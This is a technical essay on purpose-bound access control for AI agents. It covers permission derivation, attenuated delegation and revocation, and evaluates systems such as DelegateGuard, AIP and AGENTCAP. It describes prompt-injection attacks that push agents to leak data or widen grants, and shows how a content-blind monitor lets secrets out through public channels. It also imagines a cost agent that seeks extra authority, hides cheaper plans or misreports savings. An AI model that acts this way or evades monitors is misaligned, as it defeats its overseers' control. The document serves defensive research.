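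A hierarchy, like the tree of purposes that Byun and colleagues built for databases, lets a broad purpose contain narrower ones. It is only safe if narrowing a purpose never adds anything. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets*, state this as a condition. If $A(P)$ is the set of operations that a purpose $P$ permits, and $P' \sqsubseteq P$ means that $P'$ is at most as permissive as $P$, then

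$$P' \sqsubseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If `cloud-costs/stop-idle` allowed an agent to delete backups and `cloud-costs` did not, the agent could gain authority by asking for the purpose that sounded narrower.

*AC4A* (2026), an access-control framework for agents, has each application arrange its resources in a hierarchy and supply a way to compute, at run time, which permissions a given access needs. This replaces the usual choice between full access to a service and none. For example, a cloud provider could arrange its servers by department and then by machine, so that a grant could cover only one department's servers. However, the calculation doesn't determine whether the agent's purpose requires the access.

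The most detailed form is a structured contract. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) write grants in terms of effects, such as reading a record, disclosing it to someone or spending money. If a user asks an assistant to prepare the third-quarter expense summary and send it to her manager, Alice, the contract lets the assistant read that quarter's receipts and disclose the summary to Alice. Alice has to approve the summary before its release, and the grant works for 24 hours on the user's own device. A monitor can check all of these terms, but somebody has to write them for every task.

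A firm will probably want both a sentence and a contract. The monitor enforces the contract, and a reviewer can read the sentence to judge whether the contract allows more than the firm meant.

### Who may write it

The principal knows best what a job is for but may not know which of a cloud provider's permissions lets an agent stop a server. So it makes sense for a person to write the purpose and for trusted software to translate it into permissions. The software must be separate from the agent, and the firm must control what text the software reads.

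Zhu and Wang's gateway derives each certificate only from the user's authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool output, and the assistant's earlier replies and long-term memory may help the agent plan, but they can't add anything to the certificate. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains an order to export all records, the certificate still covers only the summary.

Sometimes a purpose leaves out a detail that the agent has to look up. Wei and Xiong give every source one of three roles. Data can inform the work, evidence can settle a choice that the grant left open, and authority can change the grant itself. The role depends only on where the text came from. In the expense example, the staff directory counts as evidence, so it may settle who the user's manager is. A receipt with the words "also copy finance-bob" counts as data, so the monitor blocks sending anything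 to Bob. Similarly, the cost agent could use the firm's inventory to identify test servers, but a note in a server's description could never make anyone an administrator.

The agent is the worst choice to write the purpose, since it could truthfully justify the purchasing account as a way to cut costs. But having someone else write the purpose solves only part of the problem, because the agent usually still writes the plan, which determines what access the work requires. Wei and Xiong consider this the main difference from older access control, which assumed that trusted code had fixed the possible requests in advance.

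### Useful permissions and necessary ones

Nearly any permission would help a capable agent achieve its purpose, so asking whether a permission would help is a poor way to decide whether the purpose covers it.

Let $V(S)$ be the largest saving that the cost agent can achieve with a set of permissions $S$. The agent can leave any permission unused, so adding another permission $x$ never lowers this maximum:

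$$V(S \cup \{x\}) \ge V(S).$$

If $x$ is money, administrator rights, extra computing power or a credential that doesn't expire, the left side will often be strictly larger, because these things help with almost any job. This is another case of instrumental convergence. An approver who asks only whether a permission is useful will receive true justifications and grant the resources that a power-seeking agent would want.

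The test should be whether the agent can do the job without the permission. That depends on how it does the job, so the firm has to compare plans. Suppose it has these four, all of which also require reading the bills and usage records:

| Plan | Further permissions | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Stop idle test servers | Stop test servers | 11% |
| Resize servers in every department | Administrator rights | 14% |
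| Buy a year's capacity in advance | Purchasing account | 18% |
| Do all three | All of the above | 32% |

Every permission in the table is useful. But the firm asked for 10%, and the plan that reaches it with the least authority is to stop idle test servers. The purpose therefore covers the right to stop test servers and neither of the others. If $v$ is the saving the firm asked for and $w(S)$ measures how much authority the set $S$ carries, the grant should be

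$$S^* = \arg\min_{S}\; w(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(S) \ge v.$$

Zhu and Wang state their system's aim in nearly this form, using the number of effects available to the agent as $w$.

The firm has to compare plans before it trims permissions. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an agent can draft a report from approved records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. The second plan may have only the permissions it needs and still have too many, because the agent can draft the report without disclosing the records. An auditor who looked only at the second plan would miss this.

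A permission can only be called necessary relative to a chosen plan. Requiring that *every* adequate plan use it might seem stricter, and so safer, but the agent would then be able to read the bills and do nothing about them. Resizing alone would also reach 10%, and so would buying in advance, so none of the three permissions appears in every adequate plan.

Choosing a plan also limits what the agent can do later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, points out that different paths to the same goal may use different resources and services, and that permission for one path does not necessarily cover another.

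The necessity test stops working if the purpose doesn't state how much is enough. If the target is a 13% cut, stopping idle servers isn't enough, and the firm has to choose between administrator rights and the purchasing account. (As Tarsney showed, no general ranking of power can settle that choice.) If the purpose is to "make the bill as low as possible", only the plan that uses every way of saving money is adequate. Every useful permission is then necessary, so as many permissions pass this test as passed the one it replaced.

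Wei and Xiong propose a score for how far a grant exceeds the minimum. If $C$ is the set of effects that the grant permits, and $E_{\min}$ is the smallest set with which some adequate plan would work, their over-grant index is

$$\frac{|C \setminus E_{\min}|}{|C \cup E_{\min}|}.$$

The cost agent's minimum has three members: reading bills, reading usage records and stopping test servers. If the firm adds access to the purchasing account, the index is 1/4. If it assigns the agent an operator's role with twelve effects, including those three, the index is 9/12. But adding the right to read one harmless log file instead would also give 1/4. The index has the familiar weakness of counting options equally, regardless of their value, so a firm that used it would want to give dangerous permissions more weight. Wei and Xiong have proposed the index but haven't yet validated it at scale.

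### When nobody knows what the task needs

It is fairly easy to judge which permissions are necessary for a job the firm has done many times, but much harder when the job is to find something out. If the cloud bill jumps by 30% overnight, the explanation might lie in network logs, a recent software release or another department's invoices, so nobody can list the necessary permissions before knowing the answer.

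One approach is to split the job at the point where the answer appears. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who writes "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". One certificate covers searching and showing. The gateway issues a second certificate only after the user has picked a record, and that certificate covers deleting only that record. To investigate the jump in the bill, the firm could give the agent read access, then write a separate grant for the repair. This requires an extra approval. It also leaves the agent with wide read access during the investigation, so it could learn a good deal about the firm by reading everyone's invoices.

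It is also hard to decide whether to grant permissions that the agent will use only if something goes wrong. The cost agent can stop test servers but can't start them. This limits its authority, but if it stops the wrong server, the owner has to wait for the site engineer to restart it. That may be fine during office hours. If the agent works at night, the firm might reasonably decide that an adequate plan includes undoing mistakes, and let the agent restart the servers it stopped.

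Getting a reliable list of plans is a harder problem. Wei and Xiong calculate $E_{\min}$ by searching the plans listed in a benchmark, and treat the result as only a bound when the list may be incomplete. In a firm, the agent will often draw up the list, and it may fail to think of the plan that needs the least authority. An agent that wants the purchasing account could also deliberately leave that plan out, or report that the plan would save only 8%.

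In Wei and Xiong's design, the planner must look for a plan within the existing grant before it proposes a wider grant. In the expense example, the system offers the local plan first. It labels the plan that uses an outside service as an expansion of the grant, and names the records that the service would receive. This helps if the approver trusts the planner to have looked properly. If not, the approver could ask a colleague, or a separate agent that gains nothing from the wider grant, to look for a plan that needs fewer permissions.

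### What a monitor can see

A purpose is a reason for doing something, and a monitor can't observe reasons. Mittal and Thakkar point out that a $50 payment to a given merchant may settle an invoice or be a bribe. A payment system records the same payee, amount and date in both cases.

They therefore distinguish two sets of operations. The intended use $I(P)$ contains the operations that the issuer means a purpose $P$ to cover. The admissible set $A(P)$ contains the ones that the mechanism will permit, and it acts as an observable stand-in for the purpose. For an assistant that has to pay one invoice, the purpose consists of a merchant $M$, a cap $C$ and a time window $T$. The mechanism permits a payment of amount $a$ to merchant $M'$ at time $t$ if

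$$M' \preceq M, \qquad a \le C, \qquad t \in T,$$

where $M' \preceq M$ means that $M'$ is the named merchant or one of its outlets. With a cap of $50 and a window of this week, the assistant can't pay anyone else, pay more or pay later.

In this case the stand-in matches the intention closely, but it probably won't for "idle test servers". The firm might define them as servers that carry the tag `test` and have used less than 5% of their processor for 14 days. Suppose the firm has 40 servers in mind, the rule covers 45, and 36 are on both lists. The agent can stop nine servers that nobody meant to include, such as one that sits idle until a payroll test each quarter. It also can't stop four that it should, perhaps because someone forgot to tag them. Changing 14 days to 30 would protect some of the nine, but might also prevent the agent from stopping more of the servers the firm had in mind.

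Stronger cryptography doesn't fix a poor stand-in. Mittal and Thakkar describe a signing key that a team issues for releases of one software project. If the policy language can check only whether a file's name starts with the project's prefix, a malicious file with the right name gets a valid signature. The signature scheme is still secure by its own standard, but Mittal and Thakkar count this as a failure because they judge it against $I$ instead of $A$. They accept that no proof can show whether $I$ captures what people wanted, so someone has to write the stand-in and audit it.

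Purpose binding offers limited protection against an agent that wants power, because the firm can't forbid the agent to act for the wrong reason. The cost agent might stop an idle server because it wastes money, to free capacity for a project of its own, or because the server's owner keeps refusing its requests. The log would look the same each time. But the firm can permit so few operations that the reason matters less. This is another argument for the necessity test, because every permission that is useful but not necessary adds operations that could serve some other end.

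### Letting software derive the permissions

Writing a careful contract can take longer than the task it covers, so firms will want to automate the work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that does this for a fictional company with six departments. The data consist of 600 task descriptions, each labelled with the minimum permissions the task requires, out of fifteen such as reading a database, sending email outside the company or making web requests. An independent expert also labelled tasks and agreed almost completely with the original labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.967, where 1 is perfect agreement).

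The system grants a permission only if three layers allow it:

- **Role limits** set the most that an agent working for each department can have.
- **A classifier** reads the task description before the agent starts and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- **Combination rules** remove one half of a risky pair. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the right to make web requests, unless company policy allows its department to do both.

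Noyan's main classifier is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks in about 14 minutes and kept the other 100 for testing. Noyan recommends a setting that requires a higher confidence score to grant a dangerous permission than a mild one.

To measure exposure, Noyan gives each permission 3, 2 or 1 points according to its risk. An agent with all fifteen has 31 points (four permissions at 3, eight at 2 and three at 1). The layers removed these shares of the total on the test tasks:

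| Layers in use | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Role limits | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 84.2% |
| Role limits and classifier | 84.4% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Limits set for each task therefore removed about three times as much exposure as limits set for each role. Few firms give every agent every permission, so a firm that already has role limits is a more realistic baseline. Adding the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure those limits left.

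These percentages make the system look better than it is, because they also count the removal of permissions that a task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. When Noyan added role limits to the classifier, the extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

The system is good at avoiding excess. The average task kept just under 5 of the 31 points, and only about half a point of that was unnecessary. But with the classifier alone, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and with role limits as well, 23% did. Before running the experiments, Noyan had decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lose a needed permission and precision of at least 0.90. (Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the types of permission.) No setting met both conditions. The strictest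 raised precision to 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a permission they needed.

Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, with six worked examples in its prompt. At the same thresholds, it withheld a needed permission less often than RoBERTa (11% of tasks, compared with 21%) but gave an unnecessary one more often (42%, compared with 23%).

Noyan blames the remaining errors mostly on the list of permissions. The right to read the database accounts for 34% of the risk-weighted excess, because one permission covers both harmless and sensitive records. Splitting it by sensitivity would let the system grant access to only the harmless records. This explanation is convincing for the excess, and *AC4A* also argues for finer permissions. It is less convincing for the missing permissions, which fall almost evenly across twelve of the fifteen types. Haiku roughly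 halved the number of tasks with missing permissions while using the same list, so a model that interprets task descriptions better might reduce them further.

The combination rules had no effect in the full system, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. To see whether they would help if an attacker bypassed the classifier, Noyan applied them directly to the role limits:

| Department | Reduction in the role limit | Legitimate tasks blocked |
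|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Customer Success, Finance, Legal and Compliance | 0% | 0% |

That is a lot of blocked tasks for a small reduction. The rules were based on everything a department may do, so they blocked tasks that didn't need the risky combination. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one half of the pair. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second half wouldn't block those 56, but Noyan hasn't tested one.

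### Exposure on one task and accumulation over many

Noyan's figures describe how much an agent could misuse at the start of one task. The experiment could not detect accumulation because no agent carried out any of the tasks, the classifier read each description separately, and each task began with an empty grant.

Even with 84% of its exposure removed on every task, the cost agent could still keep scheduled jobs, new accounts and reserved servers that it had obtained with permissions a task needed. Noyan estimated the excess $E_t$ only for isolated tasks, not how it changes from one task to the next, and leaves open the case closest to accumulation, where a task's scope expands over several steps.

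All the task descriptions were honest, too. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much if an attacker can alter the description, but hasn't measured how much. An agent that writes the descriptions of its own subtasks would be in a similar position to the attacker.

The labels also depend on which plan the labeler had in mind. Each task has one list of required permissions, and the test measures how well the classifier reproduces it. If whoever wrote a label was thinking of a plan that emails a report to an outside address, when an internal address would have sufficed, the classifier is scored as correct for granting outside email. The study is strong evidence that software can imitate a competent judge of necessity on ordinary office tasks with few resources, but it doesn't test whether the judge picked the plan that needs the least authority.

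Small grants do help with accumulation indirectly. An agent that never had the right to create accounts can't leave one behind.

### Certificates for single requests

Noyan's classifier decides only whether an agent gets each of fifteen permissions, so it can't express limits such as "one record" or "up to $50". Zhu and Wang's certificates can express such limits, but models had difficulty writing them correctly. Zhu and Wang asked three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 to write certificates for 55 requests. The models identified the broad class of request, such as reading or deleting, in 73% to 85% of cases, but got the limits on resources right in only 18% to 58%.

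The same weakness accounts for most of the 40 unsafe drafts that their full system accepted in 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous requests. In 24 of those drafts, the agent tried to create a record with a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. If the user wanted one entry for 23.50, a certificate that permits "create an entry" has the right purpose, but its permissions are too broad.

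Zhu and Wang then calculated what would have happened if the gateway had required properly stated limits. It would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but the share of legitimate trials that produced a draft for review would have fallen from 33% to 14%. Even without this requirement, none of the 108 legitimate trials finished without human review. Many failed because the agent made a malformed request, which newer models should do less often. Better models should also write better certificates, but people will still have to decide which mistake is worse, because when a limit is unclear, the gateway must either let the agent proceed or make it wait.

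Official advice is moving towards setting permissions for each task. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to apply least privilege to the tools each agent can use, and China's industry ministry advises firms not to run agents with administrator rights. Safety specialists increasingly recommend that an agent's permissions change with its task and widen only when someone explicitly authorises it. This advice is close to purpose binding, but it leaves each firm to work out the minimum permissions for itself, a step that proved hard in both experiments.

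Errors at this step also create work for people. If a firm gave its agents 1,000 tasks a day and derived their permissions as accurately as Noyan's full system did, about 230 would lack a permission they needed. Some would fail, and in the others the agent would have a legitimate reason to ask for more permissions.

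## Issuing permissions that can be narrowed but not widened

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, which need their own permissions. The cost agent might ask a second agent, the usage agent, to list the idle test servers from a month of usage records. If the cost agent shares its login, the usage agent can also read the bills and stop machines. It can keep doing so after the firm cancels the project, and it can share the login with a third agent.

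Attenuation, which means passing on a grant with the same or fewer rights, is meant to prevent this. DelegateGuard, a prototype by Tran-Truong and colleagues, combines attenuation with a declared purpose and a reference monitor. Its tests show fairly clearly which attacks the combination stops.

### What a grant contains

Each grant has seven fields:

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle.$$

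The holder $h$ is the agent that may use the grant, and $p$ is the purpose. $L$ lists the labels of the data that the holder may handle, $O$ the operations it may perform, and $S$ the destinations it may act on or send data to. The number of further levels of delegation allowed is $d$, and $r$ records whether someone has revoked the grant.

Only trusted software outside the agents can create a first grant, which the prototype does by filling in a template for each kind of task. For the cloud bill, the first grant and the one that the cost agent passes on might look like this:

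| Field | Cost agent | Usage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `cloud-costs/stop-idle` | `cloud-costs/stop-idle/find-servers` |
| Data labels | billing, usage | usage |
| Operations | read, write, stop, delegate | read, write |
| Destinations | test servers, finance report, shared worksheet | shared worksheet |
| Remaining depth | 1 | 0 |
| Revoked | no | no |

The labels come from connectors, the programs that link agents to each data source. The billing connector labels everything it returns as billing data, and the design doesn't let an agent remove the label. The monitor relies on these labels and never reads the data.

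Because the fields are separate lists, a grant permits every combination of their entries. The firm may want billing data to go only into the finance report, but the cost agent's grant also lets it copy billing data into the shared worksheet. To prevent that, the firm would have to issue two grants, one for billing data and the report, and another for usage data and the worksheet.

### The check on each action

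An agent proposes each action as a structured request. The request states who is acting, for what purpose, with which operation, on which destination and with what data. If the subscript $a$ marks the fields of the request, the monitor permits the action only if

$$h_a = h, \quad p_a \preceq p, \quad o_a \in O, \quad L_a \subseteq L, \quad s_a \in S,$$

and nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it. Here $p_a \preceq p$ means that the action's purpose is the same as the grant's or lies beneath it. If one condition fails, the monitor refuses. The usage agent would get these answers:

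| What the usage agent proposes | Answer |
|---|---|
| Write the list of idle servers in the shared worksheet | Permitted |
| Send the usage records to an outside address | Refused because of the destination |
| Copy billing records into the worksheet | Refused because of the data label |
| Stop a server | Refused because of the operation |

Each check takes one or two microseconds, and a log records which condition failed.

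### Passing on part of the job

The monitor applies a similar rule when an agent creates a grant for another agent. If the new grant's fields carry a prime, it must satisfy

$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d.$$

The monitor also refuses if someone has revoked the parent grant or if its remaining depth is 0. The usage agent therefore can't delegate. If the cost agent tried to give the usage agent an outside address as a destination, the monitor would refuse to create the grant, so the usage agent would never hold the wider authority.

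Each grant in a chain lies within the one above it, so every later grant lies within the first, however long the chain is. The later grants combined also lie within the first, so an agent can't use a chain of helpers to obtain a permission that the first grant didn't contain.

The cost agent can, however, increase the number of agents that hold its rights by delegating them. Delegation copies rights rather than moving them, so the cost agent can still read the usage records after it has passed that job on. The grant limits how long a chain of helpers can grow, but not how many agents the cost agent may appoint at one level. With a remaining depth of 1, it could create a thousand usage agents.

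Checking that one grant is no wider than another is also harder when grants contain optional limits. Say the firm's grant has a spending ceiling of $100 and the cost agent writes a child grant that doesn't mention spending. Software that compares only the limits stated in the child grant would find nothing wrong, and the child would have no ceiling. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It deals with this problem by testing each request against every grant in the chain, so a child that omits a ceiling inherits it. The proposal also requires that conditions can only restrict a grant. A language that can express "allow X" as well as "deny unless X" is unsafe, because a holder could add a condition that widens the grant.

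### Taking a grant back

When someone revokes a grant in DelegateGuard, the monitor marks that grant and all its descendants as revoked. It also rechecks the whole chain at each action, so a grant stops working if anything above it has ended.

The second step matters because agents often queue work for later. If the firm cancels the project on Tuesday afternoon, the usage agent may still have a job scheduled for midnight. When the job starts, its request looks normal on its own, but the monitor blocks it because the cost agent's grant has ended. The firm doesn't need to know that the usage agent exists. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a static allowlist, a fixed list of the destinations permitted in each workflow. In five tests where a worker tried to finish its job after the task had been cancelled, the allowlist let all five attempts through and DelegateGuard stopped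 all five.

Revoking a permission doesn't undo what the agents have already done with it. The worksheet remains, and so does any copy of its data. The prototype also has no expiry dates, so someone has to notice when the purpose has been served. An expiry date would end the cost agent's grant at the end of the month, but if the bill fell by 10% in the second week, a person or a program watching the bill would still have to revoke the grant then.

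### What the tests measured

The main benchmark has five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and following up with customers. The attacker plants text in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The text is meant to make an agent send data outside, create a wider grant for a helper, or act after its permission has been revoked. This gives $5 \times 3 \times 3 = 45$ attacked cases, and each has a benign twin in which the agent does only what the task requires.

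With scripted proposals, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 benign actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that this result holds by construction, because each attack attempts something the rules forbid and any correct implementation of the rules would block it. They likewise describe a run over 517,401 real Enron emails as a test of scale and of whether the components work together, because the monitor checked only labels and destinations. These tests are useful for finding bugs but provide little evidence of how hard the system is to get around.

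A multi-turn study gave a language model more freedom. Agents exchanged messages in ordinary language, read planted text, learned why the monitor had refused a request, and could revise their plan once. Across 90 runs, half of which included an attack, the model proposed 102 unsafe actions. In one email case, the monitor refused a forbidden transmission and the model requested it again.

| Multi-turn study | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
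|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs that leaked data | 38 of 45 (0.844) | 9 of 45 (0.20) |
| Benign runs that finished the task | not reported | 45 of 45 |

All nine leaks behind the 0.20 rate came from code review, whose only legitimate destination is a comment that outsiders can read. There were exactly nine attacked runs of code review, so the monitor prevented no leaks there and every leak in the other four workflows. The rate therefore depends on how many of the chosen workflows have a public destination, and it could have been 0.40 if two of the five had one.

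The study used Qwen2.5-7B, and its single-step tests also used Llama-3.2-3B. Both models are small and old by current standards. In a supporting check, models of about 70 billion parameters had leak rates of 0.13 and 0.20, again only through code review. Stronger models shouldn't change the scripted results, because the monitor's decision doesn't depend on the model. But an agent that looks for clever uses of its grant while staying within it would probably find more of them than these models did.

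The most useful experiment for a firm is one that leaves the monitor alone and introduces mistakes into the first grant:

| First grant | Attacks that succeeded (of 45) | Benign actions blocked (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| As narrow as the task allows | 0 | 0 |
| One needless external destination | 30 | 0 |
| One needless operation | 0 | 0 |
| Greater delegation depth | 0 | 0 |
| Missing data labels | 0 | 0 |
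| Missing labels and a needless external destination | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad | 0 | 45 |

Adding a single outside address to a grant for convenience allowed every attempt to send data out and every attempt to give a helper a wider grant. Only the 15 attempts to act after revocation still failed. The monitor worked as designed in all 45 cases. Some of the harmless rows may be harmless only because no attack in the benchmark used the extra operation or depth. Still, the result for destinations is a good reason to require a person's approval before any external destination is added to a grant.

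### A channel that outsiders can read

The failures in code review follow from a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues prove as Proposition 1. A monitor may check the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but if it ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends, it will let the agent send any secret through any permitted destination that outsiders can see.

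The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits, such as a comment about a bug. A second message has the same sender, purpose, labels, operation and destination, but its text is the secret. The monitor doesn't check the text, so it must permit the second message too, and an outsider reads the secret.

For example, the firm might let the cost agent post questions about its bills on the cloud provider's public forum. The agent could post "Why does a stopped server still cost money?" or the firm's negotiated prices. Either post would send billing data to the forum for the purpose of cutting costs, so the same labels fit both. Better labels would help only if someone could separate the publishable data from the rest before the agent handles it.

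The proposition no longer applies if a firm makes one of its assumptions false, for example by checking the content of messages. In a set of 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the agents' authority, a monitor that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, whereas DelegateGuard let three through. But that monitor also blocked four of the five legitimate actions, because agents often have a good reason to send confidential data to the user. A less crude filter might block fewer.

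Another way to prevent leaks is to remove the outside audience. When the researchers treated every legitimate destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero. The cost agent could write its forum question as an internal draft, and a colleague could post it. A third way is to limit quantity. A cap of 200 characters would still let a password out, but not a customer database. The cap would also need to cover the total over many posts. In a test in *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a check with no memory of earlier requests approved all 500 requests, each of which was valid by itself.

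The proposition is about secrets, but the same reasoning applies to anything else a monitor doesn't examine. If the cost agent may write to the finance team, it can report its savings or argue for access to the purchasing account, and the monitor will permit both.

### What the purpose field adds

Once a grant fixes the operations, data and destinations, adding a purpose may not restrict the agent any further. The agent states the purpose of each action it proposes, so if the grant allows the operation, data and destination, the agent can always write the grant's purpose on the request and make $p_a \preceq p$ true. The purpose check can catch an honest agent that has mixed up two jobs, but it doesn't restrict a dishonest one.

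The experiments are consistent with this. In the test with one needless external destination, the purpose was still as narrow as it should be but stopped none of the 30 attacks. DelegateGuard also resisted attacks that manipulated the purpose string, but Tran-Truong and colleagues attribute this to the limits on labels and destinations. They didn't run the benchmark with the purpose check switched off, which would be the direct test. Switching it off would probably make no difference on these attacks.

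By the rule above, a broader purpose should permit more actions, but the row for a purpose that is too broad shows all 45 benign actions blocked. A likely explanation is that the broad purpose was a string that didn't match the start of the actions' purposes, much as `operations` doesn't match the start of `cloud-costs/stop-idle`. If so, the test measured the effect of a mismatched label, and nobody has yet measured what an over-broad purpose does.

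*AGENTCAP* treats an agent's declared purpose in much the same way. Its policy lists the intents for which an agent may use each tool, such as paying a bill, and the agent picks one. Because the model supplies this intent, the system doesn't treat it as evidence of good behaviour. The system uses it to stop an agent from using a token issued for one declared purpose under an unrelated one.

The purpose guides whoever derives the permissions, lets a reviewer compare the log with it, and gives the firm a reason to end the grant. An agent whose grant lists only operations and destinations can plausibly keep it forever, because nothing in the list indicates when the job is over. The firm gets this last benefit only if the purpose is linked to revocation, which DelegateGuard leaves to its operator.

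### Tokens that agents can carry

DelegateGuard keeps all its grants in one table, so revoking a grant takes effect at once. This suits a firm whose agents and tools all go through one monitor. It works less well when an agent calls another company's service, which can't look up the firm's table. The alternative is a token that contains its own limits, which the service can check.

Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let a holder add restrictions without asking the issuer. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and computes a code from it and the token's identifier. Each new condition $c_i$ goes through the same function together with the previous code:

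$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{MAC}(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{MAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The token contains the conditions but only the latest code. The cost agent can add "usage records only" by computing the next code, then give the new token to the usage agent. The usage agent can't remove the condition, because it would need the earlier code and can't work that out from the latest one. A service that knows $K$ recomputes the whole sequence and checks that the last code matches the one in the token.

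Every service needs $K$ to check a macaroon, but anyone with $K$ can also create one without any conditions, so Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, calls each verifier a potential forger. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token but can't make one. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with narrower rights, a budget, and a sentence on why it is delegating. Services must reject a token if that sentence is missing.

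That makes the purpose compulsory at every handover, but the service only checks that the text isn't empty, so a delegation "for work" would pass. Prakash reports that AIP rejected all 600 attempts in a test of six kinds of attack, while an ordinary signed token missed two of them, delegating too many times and leaving out the reason. Like DelegateGuard's scripted cases, these attacks break rules that the format was built to check. The protocol doesn't address misuse or collusion by agents that stay within the rights they were granted.

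Budgets in AIP also show that attenuation can limit each token's spending without limiting the total. A child token's budget can't exceed its parent's, but the tokens don't draw on a shared pool. An agent with 50 cents to spend could appoint ten helpers with 50 cents each, and together they could spend $5. Prakash leaves it to the software that runs the agents to track total spending.

*AGENTCAP* puts tighter limits on each token and keeps some central control. In its example policy for a bank, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway checks the signature but also looks up whether the token still has calls left and whether someone has revoked it. An agent can pass a token on only for the same action and resource, with no more calls, no later expiry and less remaining depth. (The rule for calls leaves the same gap as AIP's budgets, unless the gateway also charges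 a helper's calls to the parent.)

It also examines some of the content that DelegateGuard ignores. The policy can mark the recipient of a payment as sensitive. The policy engine, which issues the tokens, then refuses to issue one if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as an invoice the agent has read. This prevents one kind of misuse of a permitted operation, but it doesn't check what an agent writes to an allowed recipient.

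The evidence for this design is stronger than for DelegateGuard, because the tests used an outside benchmark with 949 attacked cases and a more recent model. The attack success rate fell from 33% to 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 46% to 5% with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's completion rate on tasks without an attack also fell, by about 7 percentage points. The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tool and task descriptions, and the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o did so partly through arguments and data fields that the policies did not cover.

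*AGENTCAP*'s trust scores could cause trouble in ordinary use. Each agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7. Three refusals in a row take the score to 0.27, and the system then cuts the agent off. Each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. In the bank example, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so after a single refusal the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone. This is a reasonable way to treat an agent that is probing for gaps, but software that derives permissions fairly often leaves out one that the agent needs, and an honest agent would then lose trust for trying to do its job.

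Offline tokens are also hard to revoke, as Subramanian and Sengupta warned. AIP therefore prefers tokens that last less than an hour, so the firm can wait for them to expire instead of revoking them. If the cost agent stops one server every ten seconds, it can stop 360 in an hour. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue against fixed tokens altogether, because their contents can't change with circumstances. Instead, they treat delegation as a relationship that a central system looks up at every request, with conditions such as "only inside the company network". The firm can then withdraw permission immediately, but every request must reach the central system.

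A central lookup seems well worth the delay for permissions that could give an agent lasting power, such as creating accounts or spending money. Offline tokens make more sense for reading a few records in another company's system.

### Purpose in proposed internet standards

Most online services already use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing a password. Several proposals would add a purpose to OAuth's tokens, but their official standing varies considerably. Anyone can post an individual Internet-Draft at the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. A working group may adopt and develop a draft, which can become a published standard only after further review.

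*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) is the proposal that is furthest along. When a request enters a company's systems, a central service exchanges the outside credential for a signed token that typically lasts minutes or less. The token must have a "scope" field that captures the transaction's purpose "as narrowly as possible". An earlier version of the proposal called this field "purpose".

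The company decides what the values mean. In the draft's example, the purpose is `trade.stocks`, which covers nearly anything a broker does. Another field limits the order to a purchase of 100 Microsoft shares. A token for the cost agent could similarly name one server and the operation "stop". But the services in a chain all pass on the same token, so the design protects the original purpose from tampering but does not narrow the authority at each step. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension for AI agents.

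Coetzee goes further and ties each token to one exact action. The issuer computes a digital fingerprint of the tool, its parameters and its target, and the service recomputes it from the actual call. A token for stopping server 12 therefore can't be used to stop server 13. This is the tightest binding in any of these designs, but whoever approves the action must still judge whether stopping server 12 is a good idea. Coetzee states that the system doesn't defend against an agent that performs a harmful action it has permission for.

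*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) addresses what Cruz calls purpose drift, in which an agent reuses a token from one task for another. Each token specifies a task and its purpose, and the service checks that the requested operation is consistent with them. Somebody must first decide which operations fit which purpose, so deriving permissions is still the difficult step.

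A proposal for OAuth "missions", posted at the IETF (2026), makes the most use of purpose. A person approves a record of the task and the authority derived from it. Every token refers to that record, and the server issues new tokens only while the record's state allows it. A firm could close the mission when the cloud bill reaches its target, and the agents would get no more tokens. This links revocation to purpose, which DelegateGuard does not do, although tokens already issued would keep working until they expired.

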